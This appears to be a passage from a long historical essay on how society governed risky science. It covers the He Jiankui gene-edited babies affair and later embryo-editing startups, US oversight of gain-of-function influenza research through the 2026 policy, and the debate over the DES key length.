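Ryan Ferrell, whom He Jiankui hired to handle publicity, counted five dozen people outside the study who knew of it or suspected it before the news broke. This "circle of trust", as Ferrell called it, included a Nobel laureate, business executives, people who helped write the 2017 report and at least one Chinese politician. One of them, the Chinese genome scientist Yu Jun, was in the room while the first couples discussed their consent forms, but says he was chatting about something else and did not know of any plan to implant embryos.

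Several of the Americans objected, but only to He Jiankui himself. Matthew Porteus of Stanford, who also co-wrote the 2017 report, heard about the plan in January 2018 and spent up to 45 minutes telling him why it was wrong. "I left it at that, assuming that I had dissuaded him," he told *Science*. The team had already tried once to start a pregnancy and failed. William Hurlbut also argued against the experiment and hoped that a friendly relationship with He would let him slow it down.

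Others learned in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned that the experiment put the child's health at risk, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Bill Efcavitch, who advised He Jiankui's sequencing company, secretly hoped the experiment would fail. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, says he had discouraged the project and then urged He to get proper ethical approval. Quake's reply to the news began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" One consultant had even asked investors about their interest in a related business. Doudna found out only in the week of the summit, when she received an email with the subject line "Babies born".

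Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that the people who had direct knowledge or strong hints should have told someone, but he also explains why they might not have. Scientists share unpublished work in confidence, and someone who informs on a colleague loses the relationship, may lose other collaborators and could face a lawsuit. Porteus said he had thought about telling someone but did not know where to go. A scientist worried about work at their own university can speak to a dean, but a Stanford professor with doubts about an experiment in Shenzhen had no obvious person to call. Stanford later reviewed the conduct of Porteus, Quake and Hurlbut and cleared all three, but did not publish the details.

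Speaking up would probably have made a difference. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiment closed as soon as the public heard about it. Someone who knew in 2017 could have prevented all three births. By April 2018 it was too late to prevent the twins' birth, but not that of the third child, whose mother was still in early pregnancy at the time of the November summit.

### The verdict

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The collaborators received lighter sentences. The court found that none of the three had a medical qualification and that they had deliberately broken state rules on research and medical care.

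It used that charge because China had no binding law against what they had done. Ethical principles that two ministries issued in 2003 clearly ruled out implanting an edited embryo, but they lacked legal force. Because the editing itself was not the crime, a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict. An amendment to China's criminal code, in force since March 2021, makes implanting an edited embryo an offence in its own right.

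### Explanations for the failure

Many scientists called He Jiankui a rogue. Officials in Guangdong province investigated and supported this view. They reported that he had evaded supervision, forged ethics papers and had healthy people take blood tests in place of the fathers, but they released no documents to prove it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who defended parts of the experiment, objected that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Chen and colleagues add that Chinese science policy rewarded anyone who could claim a world first. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began.

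Baltimore, who chaired the summit's organising committee, said on stage that scientists had failed to regulate themselves, and he blamed "a lack of transparency". His explanation is true but incomplete, because He Jiankui was fairly open with colleagues he trusted, and people on both sides of the Pacific kept the work from the public.

Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son and a historian who has also criticised Asilomar, blames how the rules were made. He argues that small groups led by scientists should not have been deciding the matter, and that the 2017 committee encouraged the experiment by not ruling it out clearly enough. Hynes replied that it was "straining the facts" to suggest that the committee's report gave anyone a licence. The dates partly support Hynes. According to the Guangdong investigators, He Jiankui began assembling his team in June 2016, eight months before the report appeared,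 so the report cannot have given him the idea, although it may have persuaded him that he would be forgiven.

Hurlbut's argument is stronger on who should decide whether to make edited babies at all, and Greely largely agrees with him there. In their closing statement, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the births but also called for "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They left out the societal consensus that the 2015 summit had required. Greely thought a reader could take this to mean that scientists would settle the matter among themselves and let the public comment.

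Greely's own diagnosis is the best-supported guide to preventing another secret experiment. He wanted scientists to have a duty to report dangerous or unethical research, and somewhere to report it. The presidents of three national academies had also asked for an international mechanism. Greely admitted that the details were tricky, since whoever ran such an office would have to sift through complaints from jealous rivals and disgruntled co-workers. A duty to report also would not have moved everyone who knew about the project, least of all those looking for a share of the business. But Porteus says he had considered making a report, and one would have been enough if it had reached someone willing to act on it, such as the university in Shenzhen, which said it had been unaware of the project.

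### The dispute over a moratorium

After the births, some scientists called for a formal moratorium. Greely called this "in part political theater". He argued that scientists had already said nobody should edit babies until certain conditions were met, which was a moratorium whatever it was called. The work was also already illegal in the United States, Britain and most of Europe. An enforceable treaty would be different, but he thought it very uncertain that even years of effort would produce one. He was willing to accept the word "moratorium" as a tactical move if social acceptance was one of the conditions.

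The best-known call came in *Nature* in March 2019. Its signatories included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Doudna's collaborator Emmanuelle Charpentier. They argued that the earlier statements had not been enough and that governments, not scientists, should make the commitment. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years with no clinical use anywhere. After that, a country could choose to allow it, but only after giving public notice, consulting other countries and establishing that its own society broadly agreed.

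This proposal makes a substantive change because it sets a date and identifies who must act then. A committee of scientists can also soften its own conditions, as the Hong Kong organisers had just done, but it cannot shorten a commitment made by governments. Greely thought a moratorium unnecessary, but his complaint about that softening is some of the best evidence for one.

Charo raised a harder objection when she asked whether anyone could believe that her committee's support for a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. It probably wouldn't have, since he had ignored his own public warning within weeks. But a moratorium might have affected the people around him. Under a moratorium, someone who knew that China had promised to allow no clinical use would have had a clear breach to report, rather than an experiment that fell short of vague criteria.

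### Embryo-editing companies

No worldwide moratorium followed, and by 2025 companies were planning to make gene-edited babies without the secrecy He Jiankui had used. In May of that year, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year ban on heritable editing. They estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks fully. The next month, about a hundred scientists, entrepreneurs and others met in Berkeley to discuss the future of human reproduction. Max Berry, the co-founder of a biotechnology company, told them that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. If both estimates are right, edited babies could be born years before scientists fully understand the risks.

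The entrepreneur Cathy Tie was the first to announce a company with this aim, according to NPR (2025). "We want to be the company that does this in the light," she said. She called it Manhattan Project, soon renamed it Manhattan Genomics, and fell out with her co-founder. On 19 March 2026 she launched a successor, Origin Genomics. She proposed to get round the federal restrictions by relying on state "Right to Try" laws, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing. Origin has promised to work only in the United States. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that by September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

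The cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong has invested in a second company, Preventive, which says it wants to find out whether newer editing tools can correct serious genetic diseases safely. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises an interest in genes for height and intelligence.

Few people need heritable editing to avoid disease, because most couples who carry a genetic disorder can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Parts of Africa may have thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle cell disease. A company that hopes for a large American market will therefore be tempted to offer enhancement instead. In Berkeley, Berry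 showed a slide asserting that heritable editing "is Only for Enhancement". But experts doubt that editing would do much to raise intelligence, because it depends on so many genes.

### Edited human zygotes in 2026

In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a preprint on base editing in human zygotes, or single-cell embryos. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *Nature* published the study on 9 September. Columbia's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* explains that the team targeted one gene linked to high cholesterol and two involved in making haemoglobin, then watched the embryos for six or seven days. They did not start any pregnancies. In some experiments every cell carried the intended change and development looked normal.

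The team also found that base editing caused large deletions in chromosomes, though much less often than ordinary CRISPR. It altered other sites as the embryos grew, which left them mosaic. High levels of the RNA encoding some of the editors stopped development. Egli concluded that it is "currently not possible" to use the method safely to help people have healthy children.

In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, the bioethicists Emily Packard Dawson and Lainie Friedman Ross complained that the preprint had attracted headlines about precision before other scientists could examine it. They had a point, since the findings soon changed. In June, the preprint described embryos with no large deletions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. By September, the Columbia researchers were reporting some large deletions.

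Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told the magazine that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Any such agreement was unwritten. The statements of 2015 and 2017 restricted pregnancies, not laboratory research, and scientists in China had been base editing embryos since 2017. The Columbia team put the work through ethics review, which American law does not require for embryo research without federal money. Nucleus Genomics, a company that has advertised in the subway with the slogan "have a better baby", is supporting the next phase.

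### Rules and reporting at the end of 2026

The United States restricts heritable editing through a rider of about a hundred words that Congress has added to spending bills every year for roughly a decade. The rider forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and nobody may run such a trial without the agency's permission. Benjamin Hurlbut says the rider has "held a line". It has done more than the scientists' statements did because it names a specific agency and leaves it no discretion. But Congress must renew the rider each year, Manhattan Genomics was lobbying to revise it before the company closed, and it does not apply in other countries.

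Observers disagree about how much of the world has similar rules. Dawson and Ross write that only a few countries have placed restrictions on the science. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, calls the technique largely banned. The difference may partly come from what they count, since some countries, including South Africa, have laws that were written for cloning or fertility treatment and don't directly address editing. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national consultation began in October 2026, and that no country has a law explicitly permitting the practice.

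No binding international rule exists. In October 2026 Ross and Dawson were still calling for one, backed by credible oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). An international commission in 2020 and a World Health Organization committee in 2021 both recommended a channel for reporting suspect experiments, but there is little sign of one with the power to act on those reports. A scientist who learned of another secret pregnancy in Shenzhen could now report a specific crime to the Chinese police. If the pregnancy were in a country without such a law, the scientist would have much the same problem that Porteus had in 2018.

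## Gain-of-function research on influenza: rules written after the experiments

In the autumn of 2011, two teams of virologists submitted papers to journals reporting that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Seven years earlier, an American committee had listed such experiments among those that someone should review before they began. But as with the conditions for editing human embryos, nobody had the job of applying the list.

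"Gain of function" broadly means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such research, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, is uncontroversial. The dispute is about a much smaller class of research that scientists can expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, finds that the term's double meaning complicated American policy and public debate for a decade.

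### The warnings of 2001 and 2004

In 2001 a group of Australian scientists published the results of an attempt to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make the animals infertile. They had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones. Readers worried that someone could do the same to smallpox. The scientists had not intended to make a deadlier virus, so a rule based only on researchers' aims would not have covered the experiment.

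The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 made the subject urgent. In 2004 a US National Research Council panel chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review: those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist drugs, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. Universities had run biosafety committees since the rules that followed Asilomar, and the panel wanted those committees to check proposals for these experiments too. It also asked for a national board of scientists and security experts.

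The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only advise, and did not require anyone to check proposals. In June 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing "dual-use research of concern", its term for research whose results someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response in late 2011, more than four years later and under a new president.

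### The ferret papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, most of whom were probably infected through direct contact with birds. It did not spread from person to person, and scientists wanted to know whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison independently looked for, and found, genetic changes that would let it spread between mammals. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts.

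*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the US government funded both studies. The government could have reviewed them before funding them, but Epstein found that it had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic pathogen. Funders did not have to check whether a proposal was on the 2004 list, so the question came up only when the papers reached *Science* and *Nature* and US officials asked the NSABB for advice. By then researchers had made the viruses and described one of them at a conference. The board could influence only what was published, and it had no legal power to enforce its advice.

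In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Researchers with a legitimate need would get the full versions. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that scientists had no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of the risk of misuse. Gregory Breit's committee had done something similar with fission papers in 1940, but it already had a list of trusted readers and the cooperation of every American journal. In 2012 nobody had a workable way to decide which flu researchers around the world should see the withheld details.

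The board met again in March 2012, saw revised manuscripts and reversed itself. Its members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. They now judged that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm and that the data might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

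In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year. Unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, they paused after the result that worried people, and they decided for themselves when to resume. They ended the pause in January 2013, saying that some countries had met the conditions for safe research and others were close.

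### The first rules, 2012 and 2013

American officials wrote a rule soon after the board's March meeting, and rewrote it repeatedly over the next fourteen years. The versions differ in which research they cover and in what happens to it:

| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | Any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, if the work might produce any of seven effects | The funding agency weighs risks and benefits |
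| H5N1 framework, February 2013 | H5N1 flu (and later H7N9) that might become transmissible through the air between mammals | The health department reviews it before funding |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses that might become more deadly or more transmissible in mammals | No federal money without a waiver |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Any pathogen that might end up both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | The health department reviews it before funding |
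| Combined policy, May 2024 | Dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Replaced before it took effect |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work might produce any of seven outcomes and cause serious harm to society | No federal money |

The 2012 policy revived the board's neglected 2007 proposal. The seven effects listed in the policy closely resemble the 2004 list. H5N1 was among the 15 pathogens, so the policy would have covered both ferret studies if it had existed when the researchers applied for funding. But Epstein notes that it set no higher standard for work that could start a pandemic than for other dual-use research.

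The 2013 framework was stricter. Someone above the funding agency had to review each proposal, which reduced the conflict of interest when an agency judges work it already wants to pay for. The proposal also had to meet seven criteria, and Epstein thinks the most important was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, learning to fight it brings little benefit, and it could cause a pandemic only by getting out of the laboratory that made it.

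### Accidents, and two estimates of the risk

In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported that staff had sent out live anthrax that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with deadly H5N1. The incidents showed how easily a virus that someone had made more dangerous might get out, although none of them involved such a virus.

That summer a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Its founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and David Relman of Stanford. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined an opposing group, Scientists for Science, which argued that such work was essential and could be done safely.

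Supporters of the research expected two main benefits. If health agencies knew which genetic changes helped bird flu spread between mammals, they could look for them in samples from farms and markets. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* attributes this purpose to both ferret studies. Agencies could also decide, before an outbreak started, which strains needed a vaccine. Fouchier and Kawaoka also argued that their results had settled whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, which some virologists had doubted. This mattered for preparation because a government that believes such spread is impossible has little reason to stockpile vaccine.

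Lipsitch and his allies doubted that the benefits were large or that they required a dangerous virus. A change that helps one strain to spread may do nothing in another, so a list of such changes can't reliably identify dangerous strains. Many countries also collected too few samples, too slowly, to act on a warning. Scientists could learn a good deal by comparing natural strains, or by studying single parts of the virus that can't infect anyone. The other side replied that only a whole virus in a living animal shows whether the parts work together. Both arguments have some merit, and neither side could say how many lives the research would save.

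The two sides were even further apart on accidents. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center published an estimate in the journal *mBio* that came down to one multiplication:

chance of a pandemic = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads out of control

Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested that each laboratory had about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a single infection would spread widely. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent that a given laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year. Because such a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, the expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

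In a 2015 reply in the same journal, Fouchier estimated less than one escape every 33 billion years.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of reference class. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories working with many pathogens. Fouchier thought that record was a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory, which had a purpose-built facility, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs on hand and a plan to isolate anyone exposed. He reduced the estimate for each of these precautions in turn. That is valid if they fail independently, but one careless or badly trained person can defeat several at once. The two sides also disagreed about the virus. The human death rate for H5N1 is based on people who caught it from birds, and a strain that spreads between ferrets might be milder in humans or might not spread among people at all.

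Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an exceptionally careful one, and the higher estimate probably overstates the danger from his laboratory. But his own estimate of the risk is not believable. A few decades of safe operation can't show that a laboratory will stay safe for billions of years, and the chance of a mistake in his calculation is far greater than his estimated chance of an accident. The accidents of 2014 also happened at institutions that should have had the best procedures in the country.

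### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

On 17 October 2014 the White House responded to the accidents by pausing federal money for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible in mammals. An agency could exempt work only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

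Officials intended the pause to last until they had a new policy, and the policy took more than three years. The government held two symposia through the National Academies, paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an analysis of risks and benefits, and asked the NSABB for recommendations. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of different experiments instead of estimating absolute risks, because there was little good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

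The board's main contribution, in May 2016, was to define the research by its expected result. Earlier rules had named particular viruses, so they didn't cover work that started with an unlisted one. The board proposed to cover any work that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen that spreads easily among people and makes them severely ill, whatever they started with. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether it should have started.

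The health department adopted a version of this in December 2017 and ended the pause for its own research. Over the next seven years, it reviewed four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein reports that this low number surprised the people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals at research institutions, 63 of 361 said their institution did work that might create such a pathogen. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research never reached the reviewers. The second possibility is more worrying, but the first is also a serious problem, because the framework relied on people at NIH to recognise the research and refer it.

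The public could not easily check which it was. In a 2026 report, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department tells federal officials how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but doesn't share the number more widely.

The most contested referral decision concerned NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required the institute to stop and report back if a combined virus grew much faster than the original. At a hearing in July 2021, after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun in the same city, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute responsible, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that increased a virus's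 ability to cause disease, while Fauci used it for work that required review under the framework. NIH says the viruses in the project were too different from the pandemic virus to have given rise to it. There is still no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or at a market.

### A policy that lost its place by one day

The pandemic and the dispute about Wuhan led the White House to write new rules, released in May 2024, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new rules merged the dual-use policy and the 2017 framework and brought more studies under special review, though fewer than officials had first proposed. Epstein criticised them for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. Without it, reviewers could in theory approve a pathogen that would never have threatened anyone if a laboratory hadn't made it. The rules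 also applied only to federally funded work, although both GAO and the NSABB had recommended covering private research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that directed officials to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and withdrew its instructions for the policy.

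Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop useful, low-risk studies. The suspensions partly supported their concern. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

The order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce a replacement. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later.

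The new policy bans US federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society. Most of the outcomes come from the 2004 list, including greater transmissibility, a changed host range, and resistance to drugs or vaccines. The seven also include bringing back an extinct pathogen. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which biologists warned against in 2024. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can go ahead if a single independent body finds that it falls outside the ban.

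Scientists who apply for federal life-science money must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. The review body may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to report can lose federal funding for up to five years. These duties are much more specific than anything in the 2012 rules.

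The definition is less specific. Medical researchers routinely change which species a virus infects, for example by adapting human viruses to mice to test treatments. Whether such work is banned depends on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a cautious university and an ambitious researcher may judge that differently. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology expects the bans to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten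 oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Under the policy, a university with federal life-science funding must report its privately funded gain-of-function research every year, but a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The administration acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation.

By late 2026 the policy was not yet fully working. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue instructions to universities, which have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own reviewers. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the NIH instructions as pending and the affected research as suspended. The suspension continues until agencies have both the instructions and a working review body.

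### A list without a duty to use it

In 2004, experts listed greater transmissibility and a wider range of hosts as results to look for, and the experiments of 2011 produced both. The experts did not need to predict that the work would involve ferrets or H5N1. A rule was not especially hard to write either, since officials issued one within months of the controversy, based largely on a proposal that had been available since 2007. But for seven years, scientists could apply for federal money, and agencies could grant it, without either having to check the list.

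If a funding agency had reviewed the experiments beforehand, it might well have approved them with extra precautions, because H5N1 was a real threat and the question was important. But its officials would have decided while they could still change the design, move the work to a safer laboratory or refuse to fund it. In 2011 the NSABB could only recommend how much of two finished papers to publish.

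## DES, MD5 and SHA-1: published attacks and slow replacement

Virologists' estimates of the risk of a laboratory accident differed by a factor of millions. Cryptographers can usually make better estimates, because they can count the steps an attack needs and look up what computers cost. In 1976 two cryptographers calculated the price of a machine that could break DES, a proposed American encryption standard. The government adopted DES anyway, and a campaign group built such a machine in 1998. Two later standards, MD5 and SHA-1, had similar histories, and their attackers didn't have quantum computers or AI either.

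### The price of a 56-bit key

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver share. Someone without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense, which is called a brute-force search. A cipher can prevent this by having too many possible keys to try. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of possible keys.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) requested a cipher to protect unclassified government data. The version NBS proposed in March 1975 had a 56-bit key, which Whitfield Diffie of Stanford thought was short enough to find by trying every possible key. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls first estimating that a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. By the time he and his colleague Martin Hellman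 had finished, the estimate was $20 million for a machine that could do it in a day.

The sum is short. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A million chips that each test a million keys a second would get through 10¹² keys a second:

7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

On average, the machine would find the right key halfway through the search, after ten hours. Diffie took a draft of the article to an NBS workshop in August 1976, and the article was published in June 1977. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, summarises the draft, which put the cost of finding each key at about $5,000 and expected it to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years. Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Their machine would have needed about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key.

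The engineers at the workshop came mostly from computer and chip companies, and they thought the machine would be much harder to build. They put its cost at $72 million, gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success and did not expect it before 1990. But a Mr McDonald, the engineer who presented those figures, also described a machine costing about $1 million that would take nine years to try every key. He pointed out that chips were improving tenfold every four years, so in eight years a similar machine would need about a month.

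A second workshop in September discussed the key again. According to *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), IBM's Walter Tuchman, who led the design, thought a search machine would cost ten times Hellman's figure and that nobody would attempt one. Most participants judged 56 bits adequate for business. They would have preferred 64, but not if it meant a delay, and Motorola had indicated that a chip only 10 per cent more complex would take it about two years longer. Hellman said that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, eight more bits would have delayed an affordable search by about twelve years.

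Herbert Bright, a consultant, told the meeting that a standard "is not immutable and can always be changed later". But according to NIST's later history, *Data Encryption Standard*, the critics argued that DES would be very hard to change once it was in wide use, and that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years. NBS promised to review the standard every five years and issued it in 1977.

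Hellman also suspected the National Security Agency (NSA), which advised NBS on the design and whose work includes breaking other countries' codes. He said NSA had set the key size, while Tuchman insisted that IBM alone was responsible. Hellman was largely right about where the short key came from. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), NSA did not tamper with the design but "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to NSA's own declassified history, quoted in an encyclopedia article that SolarSPELL distributes, NSA wanted a 48-bit key, IBM had a 64-bit one, and they compromised on 56 bits.

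### The attack IBM prepared for

IBM's designers had meanwhile protected DES against a cleverer attack, differential cryptanalysis, but kept it secret. The attack compares the encrypted versions of messages that differ in a known way. If the differences between the encrypted versions follow a pattern, an attacker can use it to learn about the key without trying every possible key.

Whether such patterns appear in DES depends mostly on its S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four. Coppersmith (1994) reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and the rest of IBM's team knew of the method by 1974 and chose the tables to keep the patterns weak. An attacker would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages, more than a million gigabytes in all. There are fewer messages than keys, but the attacker would have to choose the messages and get the victim's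 machine to encrypt them.

After talking to NSA, the IBM team that designed DES kept differential cryptanalysis secret. Publishing the reasons for the S-boxes' design would have revealed the method, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The secret lasted until about 1990, when Biham and Shamir, who had found the method independently, published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. Their attack was faster than brute force against versions of DES with up to 15 rounds of scrambling, one fewer than the full cipher uses.

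But secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to trust the design. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside NSA had the expertise to analyse the cipher when IBM submitted it. At the September workshop, outsiders could see that the S-boxes were not random but could not find out why. John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use DES for large money transfers, said he grew more uneasy the more he studied it. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs recommended replacing the tables with random ones. If NBS had done so, DES would have been much weaker against differential cryptanalysis. Tuchman correctly told the critics that the structure made the cipher stronger, but they could not verify his claim.

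The same people therefore prepared for one foreseen attack and left the other to later reviews. Cost was part of the reason. The designers had to fill the S-boxes with something, so choosing good tables added hardly any cost for users, whereas a longer key needed a bigger chip at a time when DES barely fitted on one. But Diffie said that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key, so chip size was a weaker excuse than it sounded.

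Different people also controlled the two decisions. A small team at IBM could strengthen the S-boxes before anyone used the cipher, but key length involved IBM, NBS, the chip makers and NSA, and NSA wanted a shorter key. A short key favours whoever can afford the search machine, which in 1977 meant a few governments, while a mathematical shortcut would eventually have helped anyone who found it. NSA acted much as it would have if it wanted American banks to be safe from everyone except itself, though this motive is an inference.

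### From the estimate to the machine

For the next two decades, cryptographers kept refining their estimates of what a key search would cost. Diffie lists the main estimates in a table, and the last row describes a machine that somebody built.

| Source | Cost of machine | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie, first estimate, 1975 | $650 million | a week |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976–77 | $20 million | 10 hours on average |
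| NBS workshop, 1976 | $72 million, not before 1990 | about 10 hours on average |
| Robert Jueneman, 1981 | $500,000, by 1985 | an hour |
| Michael Wiener, 1993 | under $1 million | three hours |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 | under $250,000 | about 4.5 days on average |

Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, designed his machine in detail, including the cabinets, and remarked that a director there could hide the cost in a departmental budget. That same year, NIST renewed DES for another five years. In 1997, volunteers pooled their computers over the internet and won a prize by finding a DES key in five months. The following year, another group found one in 39 days.

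The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, accused the government of pressing companies to use DES without revealing how easy it was to break. EFF built a machine to show how easily DES could be broken, and says it cost "less than $250,000". NIST's figure of about $130,000 may cover only the hardware. On 15 July 1998 the machine found a key after 56 hours, according to O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998). Rambus's description of the design gives its speed as more than 92 billion keys a second. At that rate, the machine had searched about a quarter of the possible keys, which was somewhat lucky because an average search covers half.

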